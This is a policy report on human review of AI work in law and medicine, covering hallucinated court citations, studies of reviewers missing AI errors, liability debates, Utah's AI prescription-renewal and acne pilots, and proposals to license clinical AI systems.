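The most visible failures of review are court filings that cite cases AI has invented. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the researcher Damien Charlotin had identified 2,334 court cases involving AI hallucinations worldwide by late November 2026. Apart from a few judgement calls, Charlotin includes only decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (Lee, 2026), a British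 barrister's list, includes both suspected and confirmed cases.

The number of new cases may be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the decline mainly to better AI tools and does not consider hallucinations a major problem. Some of the decline may only reflect the time it takes to find cases. The database held about 712 cases at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Subtracting the 2026 cases from the latest total leaves 944, so Charlotin has probably found more than 200 older cases since then.

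In an October 2025 analysis that Willison quotes, Riana Pfefferkorn found that people without lawyers accounted for the majority of the US cases. Courts can fine these litigants or reject their filings, but the litigants were not breaching a professional duty and have no licence that could be revoked.

Lawyers who failed to check AI's work have mostly faced financial penalties. In Delaware, a federal magistrate judge found that three attorneys had broken conduct rules and imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility anyway. Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* reports that a Florida lawyer whose filings contained at least 46 hallucinations was fined and referred to the state bar. In New York,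 a federal judge ended a case over false citations and later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 in costs, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. Ending a case can also punish the client, who had less chance than the lawyer to catch the mistake.

Lawyers who misused AI have more often lost the right to practise when they were also dishonest. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended one for six months over hallucinations in a brief and false statements about his use of AI. *Matter of Mike Singh SETHI, Attorney* (Mullane, 2026) extended the suspension to immigration courts. Ohio's supreme court indefinitely suspended a Cleveland attorney who had been dishonest about four invented cases and had committed other violations (Court News Ohio, *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations*, 2026). An Ontario lawyer who lied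 about using ChatGPT may be the first in Canada to be suspended partly because of AI (Mach, *Law Society Tribunal temporarily suspends lawyer’s license after finding she lied*, 2026). But a British tribunal banned a foreign lawyer for repeatedly failing to verify AI-assisted submissions (Dino, *UK tribunal bans foreign lawyer over AI-generated false case citations*, 2026).

Unchecked AI work is harder to detect in accounting than in law. An opposing lawyer can look up a cited case in minutes, but outsiders cannot see an auditor's working papers. One failure at an accounting firm came to light because the work was public. In October 2025 Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000 for an Australian government report that was partly produced with AI and contained invented references. The report was consulting work, which requires no audit licence, so the errors did not threaten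 the firm's right to sign audits.

### Whether reviewers notice wrong advice

An invented case is an unusually easy mistake to catch. A wrong diagnosis or a misreading of a real case may look reasonable to an expert. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong. These are the percentages of ratings that the radiologists got right:

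| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80 | 20 |
| Moderate | 81 | 25 |
| Extensive | 82 | 46 |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

Explanations of an AI model's advice may not help clinicians much in spotting its errors. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were right 73 per cent of the time. Advice from an ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while advice from a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3 points. Images showing which parts of an X-ray had influenced the biased model did not significantly reduce this loss of accuracy. The result raises doubts about FSMB's policy,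 which relies on doctors being able to interpret a tool's reasoning.

Training may not be enough either. In a randomised trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors who had all received 20 hours of instruction in using AI. Those shown chatbot advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases scored about 73 per cent, compared with about 85 per cent for those shown advice without those errors.

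All three experiments used test cases instead of live patients, and the researchers planted far more errors than a leading model would probably make on such cases. Reviewers in practice would therefore see fewer errors, but they might also catch a smaller share of them, because people tend to overlook things they rarely see.

A large Swedish trial shows that human review can work when it is designed to suit the AI tool. The MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women either to standard breast screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI scored each image for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the images, and two read those with the highest scores. In the AI group, radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings and found 29 per cent more cancers, with no significant increase in false alarms. They had a narrow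 task and a system that pointed them to the riskiest images, whereas a lawyer reviewing a chatbot's draft must usually work out which parts to check.

Reviewers can also do harm by rejecting good advice. In a randomised study by Goh and colleagues (2024), 50 doctors diagnosed written cases with or without GPT-4. Those with it scored 76 per cent and those without it 74, but GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points more than the doctors without it. Commerford and colleagues (2022) found a similar reluctance to rely on AI among auditors, who proposed smaller corrections to a company's estimates when the contrary evidence came from their firm's AI system than from a human specialist.

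Results like these support an opinion piece in the medical journal JAMA, which Owens describes. In it, the former White House adviser Zeke Emanuel and his coauthors argue that AI is or soon will be better than doctors at many thinking tasks, and that keeping humans in the loop may lead to worse outcomes. The argument is strongest when AI has all the facts, as GPT-4 did in Goh's study, and weaker when the doctor knows something the AI wasn't given.

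Reviewers may also lose skill as they use AI. In an observational study of four Polish centres, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined colonoscopies performed without AI. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of them before the centres introduced AI for other colonoscopies, and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The patients or the doctors' workload may have changed too, so the study does not prove that AI weakened the doctors' skills. If it did, relying on human review will become less safe as professionals use AI more.

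### How long a reviewer has for each decision

The savings from AI depend on one person signing for more work than before. The table assumes that a professional spends seven hours a day on review and that 1 per cent of the AI's outputs contain a serious error. The shares of errors caught are invented and assume that people catch fewer when they hurry.

| Outputs to sign each day | Time for each | Serious errors | Share caught | Errors signed |
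|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 10 minutes | 0.42 | 80% | about 1 in 12 days |
| 420 | 1 minute | 4.2 | 50% | about 2 a day |
| 2,100 | 12 seconds | 21 | 20% | about 17 a day |

In the last row, the reviewer signs 50 times as many outputs as in the first, and about 200 times as many errors. Reviewing all 2,100 outputs for ten minutes each would take 50 reviewers and remove much of the saving. The signature looks the same in every row, so a patient or client cannot tell whether the reviewer spent ten minutes or 12 seconds on the output.

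Auditors deal with this by checking the riskiest items and a sample of the rest, and investigating further when the sample reveals a problem. Sampling works for invoices because the company can correct its accounts before publishing them, but it works less well for prescriptions because a patient may have taken the wrong drug before anyone checks. A regulator that relies on human review could limit the number of outputs per reviewer, or plant known errors to find out how many each reviewer catches.

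### Who should pay when the reviewer could not have known

The AMA accepts that doctors have duties when they use AI, but not that they should be liable for every failure. Its 2026 liability brief divides responsibility among doctors, developers and health care organisations. The AMA argues that doctors cannot be expected to protect patients from problems in AI's design and deployment that they do not control, according to Vaidya (2026) in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*. The framework also targets indemnification clauses, according to Bruce (2026) in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*. These clauses can make a customer cover a vendor's legal costs, even when the vendor is at fault.

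*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that in November the AMA called for laws to protect doctors from liability when AI they used as intended injures a patient. The AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations, and it wants hospitals and insurers that require doctors to use a particular product to be responsible for any resulting harm. Bettelheim describes an Alabama case over a heart screening tool, in which the developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. Vendors can include the same term in any contract, even with a hospital that gives its doctors 12 seconds per decision.

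The AMA's position, which can seem to give doctors the final say without the liability that goes with it, is more reasonable if liability depends on what the doctor could have known. A doctor can notice that a drug is dangerous for a patient but may have no way of knowing that the system used incomplete laboratory results, which is one of the AMA's examples.

If a vendor's instructions require doctors to verify every output, a doctor who had no time to do so has not used the product "as intended" and may lose the protection. The protection would also leave some patients without compensation unless legislators made someone else pay. Doctors could still face discipline, because a medical board's investigation is separate from a lawsuit, and FSMB's policy still holds doctors accountable for harm from AI.

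Lovén (2026) argues in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* that licences certify human judgement, and that it is unclear what they certify when AI has supplied much of that judgement. One option Lovén raises is a credential whose holder is strictly liable for any AI work they sign, so an injured client would not have to prove carelessness. The credential would then certify that the holder is willing and able to pay for mistakes, as well as to look for them.

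An invented example shows how this could encourage safety. Suppose a signer approves 10,000 outputs a year, one in 2,000 causes harm, and the average claim is $100,000. The five claims would cost $500,000, or $50 per signature. A tool that caused a tenth of the harm would reduce that to $5, so signers and their insurers would have a strong reason to prefer it. Regulators would need to require insurance, because otherwise people with few assets could sell cheap signatures and be unable to compensate clients who were harmed.

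The main objection is that the signer may take the blame for other people's decisions. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. An audit firm is a better candidate for strict liability than an employed doctor, because the firm chooses its tools, sets its fee, decides how much to check and can refuse to sign. A doctor can do few of those things when the hospital has chosen the AI product and set the pace of work. Holding the doctor strictly liable would also give the hospital little reason to slow down unless the hospital had to pay the claims.

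None of these proposals helps when no professional reviews the individual decision. FSMB (2026) has formed a workgroup on AI that performs clinical functions with little or no direct physician supervision. Utah is moving ahead with a pilot of AI prescription renewals, although its medical board called for suspending the pilot, according to Public Citizen's *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2026).

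## Utah's AI prescribing pilots and the medical board's objection

Utah officials describe their agreement with the company Doctronic as the first to let an AI system legally take part in decisions about renewing prescriptions. Authorising a renewal is an act reserved for licensed professionals, and the agreement includes a stage in which doctors will not review most of the AI's decisions. The state's medical board asked officials to suspend the pilot. The officials refused, and in October 2026 they approved another company's AI to examine people with acne and write their first prescription.

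### A promise not to enforce the law

Utah allowed Doctronic's pilot through "regulatory mitigation", a temporary relaxation of particular rules in return for monitoring, without licensing Doctronic or changing the state's practice act. The Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can offer mitigation to a company only if the agency that regulates the industry agrees, according to the Office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. For medicine, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing, which enforces the state's licensing laws. The medical board only advises the Division, so the Office and the Division did not need the board's consent.

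The heads of both agencies and Doctronic's chief executive signed the agreement on 23 and 24 October 2025, although the published version is still called *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The Division promises in the agreement not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice as long as the AI only renews prescriptions and follows the agreed procedure, but federal law still applies.

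The Division also promises not to discipline a clinician who had no contact with the patient merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal the AI handled. This clearly breaks from the rule that a licensed professional answers for AI's work. Once the AI issues renewals by itself, probably nobody will risk losing a licence over a bad one. The Office can still end the agreement at any time, and injured patients can still sue.

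### One renewal, step by step

Suppose a man in rural Utah is about to run out of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, and has no refills left. Under the agreement, he would go through these steps:

1. Doctronic tells him that he is dealing with AI, how it will use his data and how to complain to the Office. He must acknowledge this before going further.
2. He opens a free account, and an outside company verifies his identity. This stops people from collecting extra drugs through several accounts.
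3. He photographs his pill bottle or an old label. The system reads the drug and dose, and checks that the name matches his.
4. The system looks him up in Surescripts, a service that holds records of the drugs pharmacies have dispensed. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, a doctor licensed in Utah takes over.
5. The AI asks why he takes lisinopril, whether it is working, and whether he has had side effects, new illnesses or recent laboratory tests. It also asks about allergies and everything else he takes.
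6. The AI compares his answers with clinical guidelines, then approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers him to a doctor. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI and can also refer it to a doctor.

The patient can ask for a human at any point. The AI may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. After a limited number of renewals, the patient must see a clinician in person or by video.

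The fifth step is the weakest because the AI depends on what he knows. High blood pressure usually causes no symptoms, so he may not be able to tell whether lisinopril is working. A critic quoted by Drug Topics (2026) points out that Doctronic's AI, unlike a pharmacist, cannot measure a patient's blood pressure.

The agreement lists 192 drugs, from vitamins to antidepressants and blood thinners. The Office says the list leaves out injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list includes metformin, five statins and levothyroxine, the standard thyroid drug. The Office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) gives metformin, statins and thyroid tests as examples of where recent laboratory results help.

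### Review, reporting and insurance

Doctors review fewer of the AI's decisions as the pilot grows:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month |

In every phase, doctors also decide the cases that the AI refers to them. The agreement lists several performance measures, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no minimum score for moving to the next phase. Officials later said Doctronic must first demonstrate "consistent safety" but gave no figure. A review of 250 patients can reveal common mistakes but may easily miss rare ones.

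Doctronic must send the Office a monthly report with the number of requests its AI accepted and denied, how many of each a doctor reviewed, and how often the doctor agreed. It must also report complaints and any harm it learns of, provide a random sample of cases with names removed, and submit a final report within 30 days of the end of the pilot.

The agreement does not require insurance, but Doctronic has obtained malpractice cover, according to Medical Economics (2026). In May 2026, however, the Office found that Doctronic's terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. A patient harmed by a wrong renewal might have had to fight those terms in court before an insurer paid anything. The Office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. Its later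 slides for the medical board, State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, list changes to the terms among the improvements to the pilot.

### What Doctronic showed before launch, and the results since

Doctronic's main evidence before launch came from urgent care, not renewals. Its proposal cites a study, co-authored by the company's two founders, that compared the AI's conclusions with those of clinicians in 500 telehealth visits. The leading diagnosis matched in 81 per cent of visits and the treatment plan in 99.2 per cent. When the diagnoses differed, an expert review found the AI's performance better in 36.1 per cent of cases.

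Those results suggest that the AI can handle a new complaint much as a clinician would. Renewing a prescription instead requires checking whether anything has changed since a doctor chose the drug. The match between treatment plans is also hard to interpret because many urgent care patients need similar, simple treatment even when the diagnosis is uncertain.

The state published results from the first five months in May 2026, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives the main percentages. Applied to 100 requests, they work out roughly as follows:

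| What the AI did | What the doctors thought | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | First doctor agreed | 66 |
| Recommended renewal | First doctor wanted more information, but a second found renewal appropriate | 4 |
| Recommended renewal | Neither doctor found renewal appropriate on the information available | 2 |
| Referred the case to a doctor | Doctor agreed with the referral | 19 |
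| Referred the case to a doctor | Doctor thought the AI too cautious | 9 |

The AI therefore matched the first doctor in about 85 of 100 cases. A system that approved every request would have matched in about 74, assuming the doctors would have renewed the prescriptions in the last row. The AI did more than approve everything, but high agreement is easier to reach when most requests are routine.

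By the most favourable published figure, at least one doctor supported 97 per cent of the renewals the AI recommended. This measure is generous because a second doctor reviewed only the cases in which the first had objected, so the second review could raise the rate but not lower it. The doctors also worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small. The Office has since started an independent evaluation.

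The two cases in the third row matter most for the later phases. In phase one, a doctor can ask the patient for more information before the pharmacy receives anything. In phase three, the patient would normally get the drug, and the monthly sample would include no more than about one in ten such cases. This may be acceptable if the mistakes are mild, and some evidence suggests they are. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* said nobody had reported a serious safety incident and that Doctronic had rated none of the disagreements above "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the Office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

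The pilot was still in phase one seven months after it began. So far, Utah has tested the AI only with a doctor checking its approvals.

### The board's letter and the state's refusal

In a letter dated 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the pilot immediately "pending further discussion". Eleven of the 14 board members signed it: eight doctors and three physician assistants. They said they had learned of the agreement only after the system was in use. They argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, check for side effects and interactions, and adjust the dose if necessary. Without that, a patient could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

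The complaint about consultation is hard to dismiss. Doctronic said in its proposal that the medical board could learn from the pilot, and it promised to share performance results with the board. About two and a half months passed between the signatures and the public announcement on 6 January, enough time to ask the board for comments.

The two agencies replied the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). They declined to suspend the pilot because, in their view, it already met the standard of care, since a doctor was reviewing every renewal. They added that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that the Office could change or cancel the pilot, and that the board's role was advisory. In a footnote, they objected that the board should have made its recommendation in a public meeting.

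The agencies' main reason applies only to phase one. The board was objecting to the later phases, and having a doctor review the first 250 patients does not show that later patients will be safe without that review. But suspension was not urgent in April, since nobody was getting a renewal without a doctor's approval.

In its medical argument, the board also describes better care than many patients receive. The Office notes in its May memorandum that a covering clinician often works through a queue of refill requests with little review of each patient. Utah pharmacists may already give emergency refills of some drugs without the prescriber's approval. But the Office admits that these comparisons are not a complete defence, because pharmacists and emergency doctors can see and talk to the patient. It also admits that up-to-date records matter most for chronic conditions.

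The Office nevertheless decided not to require Doctronic to obtain patients' full medical records. Doctronic would have to recommend that patients either share the records or have a free video appointment, and ask those who declined why. The Office worried that a firm requirement would exclude people without a regular doctor, who make up about 22 per cent of Utah adults. But the stricter option would have accepted the free appointment in place of records, so it would have excluded only people who could not or would not take a video call, probably a much smaller group.

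Board members had more success with their objections to particular drugs. After members of the medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns, the Office proposed removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug. It also proposed that the AI ask patients on some blood thinners about new medicines, recent or planned procedures, and signs of bleeding, including in the brain. The AI would refer anyone who reported a problem, and all patients on these blood thinners would need to see a doctor after about 90 days. The slides for the board show that one drug came off the list. The letter did not stop the pilot, but it gave members more influence, because the Office also set up a joint working group with the board.

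### The arguments over access and accountability

Supporters argue that patients are harmed when they run out of medicine. Doctronic says in its proposal that all but five Utah counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least part of the county, and the Office says new patients can wait weeks or months for an appointment. An AI could renew an eligible prescription in minutes. The Office also cites an estimate that failure to take medicine as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States.

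That number is a poor guide to what this pilot could achieve. Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's founders, attributes about 30 per cent of the problem to difficulty in getting a prescription, but his figure includes people who cannot afford the drug. The AI helps only those whose prescription has run out and whose drug is on the list, and some of them would have renewed it in time another way. The Office said in its early update that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it planned to measure most of them in later phases.

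Doctors' organisations have mostly focused on oversight. John Whyte, who heads the AMA, told Fortune (2026) that medicine involves "judgment, context, and accountability" as well as answers. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine specialists, urged the board to press for strong safeguards.

On 30 July, the consumer group Public Citizen and ten other organisations went further, writing to the FSMB to ask it to push state boards to oppose AI renewal systems until regulators had reviewed their safety and legality. They want a licensed clinician to review each patient's circumstances and remain accountable for the decision, and they want records of when doctors overrule the AI. They also argue that technology officials should defer to medical boards on clinical questions. But the FSMB cannot give orders to its member boards. Utah's board had already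 opposed the pilot without being able to stop it, and only the legislature could give it a veto.

The letter also warns that doctors under pressure may approve whatever the AI recommends. This risk is a reason to distrust phase one as well as phase three. It also weakens the organisations' own proposal unless doctors have enough time for each case.

The organisations rely partly on Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, and her article *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). They cite her concern that AI companies protect themselves by contract while injured patients struggle to get the records that would show what went wrong. The Doctronic agreement gives this concern some support. It requires the company to log every decision but exempts its AI from telehealth providers' usual duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients.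 Mello is now on the state's list of health care AI advisers.

The organisations also cite Mello and other legal scholars, who argue that software that prescribes by itself is probably a medical device. The federal Food and Drug Administration would then regulate it, and Utah cannot waive that agency's rules. However, the agency has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

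### An AI that examines patients for acne

In October 2026 the same two agencies approved a pilot by Magic Health, which trades as Nolla Health, to treat only mild to moderate acne. Customers pay $4.99 a month for an app, scan their faces and fill in a medical history. The AI decides whether they have acne, scores its severity and chooses from eight approved treatments, according to TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026).

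| | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI does | Renews a prescription | Examines the patient and writes a new prescription |
| Drugs | About 190 | Eight, all applied to the skin |
| Doctor reviews before the pharmacy receives it | First 250 patients | First 100 prescriptions |
| Doctor reviews afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients, weekly |
| Later monthly sample | 5 to 10 per cent | At least 10 per cent |

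Nolla's AI does more of a doctor's work. With a renewal, a clinician has already diagnosed the patient and chosen the drug, but Nolla's AI has to work out whether the spots are acne at all. The drugs are much safer, though. Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, says their side effects are limited to irritation or dryness of the skin. A bigger risk may be that someone with a different skin condition uses the wrong cream for months instead of seeing a doctor. Reviewers would have trouble catching the misdiagnosis if they saw only the scan and answers the AI used.

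The second agreement, Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), fixes some weaknesses in the first. Nolla's terms of service may not limit its liability for harm caused by the AI's output, and the Office must see them before launch. Nolla's 12-month trial starts when customers can use the product, whereas Doctronic's started at signing, so part of it passed before the system had any patients. Doctronic's first year ended in October 2026, though its agreement allows one extension of up to 12 months.

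Nolla's AI was already prescribing for some patients in October, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. A doctor has to approve the first 100 prescriptions, so headlines about prescriptions "without a doctor" are premature. Utah does not appear to have published any results yet.

The state has also approved pilots by Legion Health and August AI (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). The Office has asked the medical board to help it evaluate about 40 more proposals. The board would then be involved before launch, as it wanted, but the Office and the Division would still decide which proposals to approve.

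## Proposals to license AI systems or the companies that run them

Utah lets AI prescribe under temporary agreements, negotiated with one company at a time, in which the state promises not to enforce the law. Several proposals would instead give clinical AI a lasting legal status. In England, a regulator has already authorised a law firm built around an AI system. The proposals differ on whether to license a company, an AI system or a particular task. They would also require very different evidence, and only one would make an AI system take the same exams as doctors.

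Suppose a company wants its AI to do more for the woman with the urinary infection than a chatbot can. The AI would diagnose simple infections like hers and send a prescription for nitrofurantoin to a pharmacy, with no doctor approving each case. What the company would have to do depends on the design. The table adds Garfield AI, the English law firm, for comparison:

| | What receives permission | Who decides | Main evidence | Role of human exams |
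|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero Institute's model bill | A company | A state licensing official | Performance at least as good as a prudent human professional's | None specified |
| AMA framework | An AI system, for a defined clinical task | Not the AMA, which has no power to grant it | Clinical evidence, then continued good performance | None in its stated principle |
| Bergman and colleagues | An AI system, for defined work in one setting | A new federal office | Exam scores, then supervised practice | The AI must match the median candidate |
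| Healthy Technology Act | An AI system, to prescribe | A state and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Whatever the state and the FDA require | None |
| Garfield AI | A law firm | Solicitors Regulation Authority | Checks on the firm's procedures | Its solicitors must have qualified |

### Licensing a company, a system or a task

The most detailed proposal is Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures. The institute is a policy group founded by Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir. The bill would create a new type of health care provider, which must be "a corporate or legal entity". A company with the highest grade of licence could diagnose, treat and prescribe without a human reviewing each case, but could not prescribe controlled drugs. These terms are from version 2.0, released in August. Version 2.1 followed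 on 25 September with the same main terms, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), an article by the doctor Azra Bihorac.

The licence would bring duties that an ordinary chatbot's developer does not have. The company would have to act in the patient's best clinical interest, keep advertising out of consultations and tell patients that they are dealing with AI. In return, health insurers could not refuse to cover a service solely because an AI had provided it.

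Cicero argues that people will use medical AI whatever legislators do, so states should supervise it instead of leaving patients with unregulated apps. The argument is sensible, but the bill would not cover most of those apps. It exempts AI that only suggests a diagnosis or treatment, even directly to a patient, unless the condition is critical or urgent. The woman's original chatbot would therefore need a licence only if it also issued the prescription.

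The exemption also depends on how serious the condition appears at the time. Nitrofurantoin works in the bladder but poorly in the kidneys, so a doctor would ask about fever and back pain before prescribing it. A chatbot that doesn't ask may treat a kidney infection, which can be urgent, as a simple bladder infection. The bill classifies a condition by the information "reasonably available" during the consultation. A regulator could argue that information was available if an obvious question would have revealed it, but the developer would reply that the patient never mentioned a fever.

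The AMA published a different design on 13 October 2026. Its principle is that "Clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance." *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* (Vaidya, 2026) describes four questions covering which tasks an AI may perform, in which situations, and who is accountable. The framework uses "licensure", but a footnote that Bihorac quotes defines it as authorisation for a defined clinical capacity, "not licensure to practice medicine".

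The two designs could allow the woman's AI to do much the same work. A company with a Cicero licence may act only within its model's tested abilities and intended use, so approval to treat urinary infections would not let it treat heart failure. The designs differ more in legal status. Cicero would make the company a provider that has its own patients and bills for treating them, while the AMA wants to avoid suggesting that anything other than a person practises medicine. Some of its members would go further, and a resolution that the AMA (2026) published for its June meeting proposed model legislation against independent licences for AI "providers".

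Eric Bressman and colleagues argued in JAMA Internal Medicine in 2025 that regulators should license and supervise generative AI as they do clinicians. In April 2026 Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Zeke Emanuel endorsed the idea in JAMA and set out a plan for AI that works without a human approving each step. Under the plan, an AI would pass exams, work under supervision in a clinic and then receive a licence for defined tasks in that setting. At first it might be allowed to take medical histories and recommend next steps, but not to prescribe without a clinician.

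The federal Healthy Technology Act, which Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025, is much narrower. Federal law requires a prescription from a practitioner "licensed by law". The bill would let an AI system count as such a practitioner if a state statute authorised it to prescribe the drug and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised it. This would remove a federal obstacle without creating a licence. A Cicero licence might meet the state condition, but Cicero also wants to license services that have no FDA clearance, and those services would not meet the federal condition. A similar bill from 2023 did not pass, and the current one will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

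### How England authorised Garfield AI

The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors and law firms in England and Wales, announced in May 2025 that it had authorised Garfield AI. The firm helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. Its AI drafts claim documents and reminder letters, with letters starting at £2 each. Conducting litigation is a reserved activity, so the firm needed authorisation to offer the whole service.

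The SRA could authorise Garfield under existing law and with an existing type of licence, because it already authorises firms as well as individual solicitors. It checked that Garfield had procedures for reviewing the quality of its work, keeping clients' information confidential and avoiding conflicts of interest, and asked how the firm would manage the risk of hallucinations. Garfield's system does not suggest case law, which removes the best-known source of invented material, and it needs the client's approval before it takes a step.

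Named solicitors at Garfield remain accountable for everything the system produces, including documents they haven't read, and the firm must carry the same minimum insurance as other firms. One of the founders, the solicitor Philip Young, planned to check every output at first and only samples later. Doctors' review in Utah is meant to shrink in the same way, but the state has promised not to discipline the named prescriber over renewals that the AI handles alone.

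This approach suits debt claims better than it would suit medicine, because a debtor can dispute a mistaken claim, and a judge can reject it, before anyone has to pay. A patient who takes the wrong drug has no such protection. The work is also narrow enough that the firm could exclude case law, which its AI handles badly. A general legal chatbot could not exclude its weak areas without refusing many of the questions people ask.

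### What an applicant would have to prove

Bergman's plan requires the AI to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three Steps of the medical licensing exam (USMLE) and on any relevant specialty exam. This standard is higher than the one for humans, since most candidates score above the pass mark. The best models would probably meet it easily, judging by their scores on practice questions, so the exam would exclude few serious applicants.

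It would also be awkward to run. Because Step 1 is now pass or fail, the exam's owners would have to work out its median from scores they no longer report. They would also need to test the model on secure questions without letting the developer keep a copy. Step 3 would add computer simulations, which most tests of AI have left out. In these, candidates order tests and treatments as a patient's condition changes. But the cases begin with a written history, so they would not show whether the AI asks the woman about back pain.

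The supervised period in Bergman's plan would provide that evidence, because clinicians would review the AI's work with a set number of real patients. Even if reviewers found no serious errors in 250 cases, the size of the first phase of Utah's Doctronic pilot, the true rate of serious errors could plausibly be as high as 1.2 per cent. To be reasonably confident that it was below one in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 cases without a serious error. A small rural clinic, which is Bergman's example of where such an AI might work, could take a long time to see that many patients with the same problem.

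Under Cicero's bill, a state licensing official would publish benchmarks designed to show that an AI performs at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider" in the same specialty. These could include clinical tests, results for different groups of patients, and outcomes in real use. The bill does not mention the USMLE, but an official could add it. A company would normally spend at least two years on a provisional licence before receiving a full one, though it could ask for faster approval if its AI had clearly met the benchmarks.

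During that time the official could limit the number of patients or the areas the company served. But the bill lets the company exceed those limits for anyone who consents and has a doctor's referral or statement that they are in high need. People qualify if they live in an area short of health professionals, have several chronic conditions, or cannot see a suitable clinician within a reasonable time. That could make the limits weakest for some of the patients most likely to be harmed by a mistake. The official could still require doctors to review a set number of cases, because the exception does not apply to that requirement.

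The FDA has shown that a regulator can demand evidence about a particular task. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for diabetic damage without a specialist interpreting them. In a study of 900 patients at primary care sites, the system correctly identified about 87 per cent of those with more than mild disease and 90 per cent of those without it. Sherman told regulators that in December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, an AI agent that adjusts insulin doses within limits set by a clinician. The IDx-DR study tested the system on the people it would serve, so an exam score would have added little. This method is harder to use for an AI that accepts any complaint, because no single trial could cover every condition patients might have.

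### Who decides, and what happens if the state is late

Cicero gives the decision to the head of a state's licensing division, not its medical board. The official has 30 days to tell a company that its application is incomplete. If the official says nothing, the application counts as complete, and the state has 90 more days to decide. Suppose the company applies on 1 March and hears nothing:

| Date | What happens |
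|---|---|
| 31 March | The application counts as complete |
| 29 June | The 90-day deadline passes, and the company swears that it has met the minimum requirements |
| 29 June | The state must issue a provisional licence |
| 27 September | The automatic licence expires, unless the state has already made a decision |

A full ethics review can extend the deadline by 30 days. The automatic licence lasts only 90 days, but during that time the company could treat patients based on its own statement about safety. An official who had not read the application would probably not have limited the number of patients or required doctors to review cases.

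Utah already has about 40 more health care AI proposals to assess. If an official received that many complete applications at once, meeting the deadline would require a decision about every one and a half working days. Companies need some protection from regulators who never answer, but a safer rule would let the company ask a court to order a decision, or refund its fee, while keeping the AI away from patients until someone had examined the evidence.

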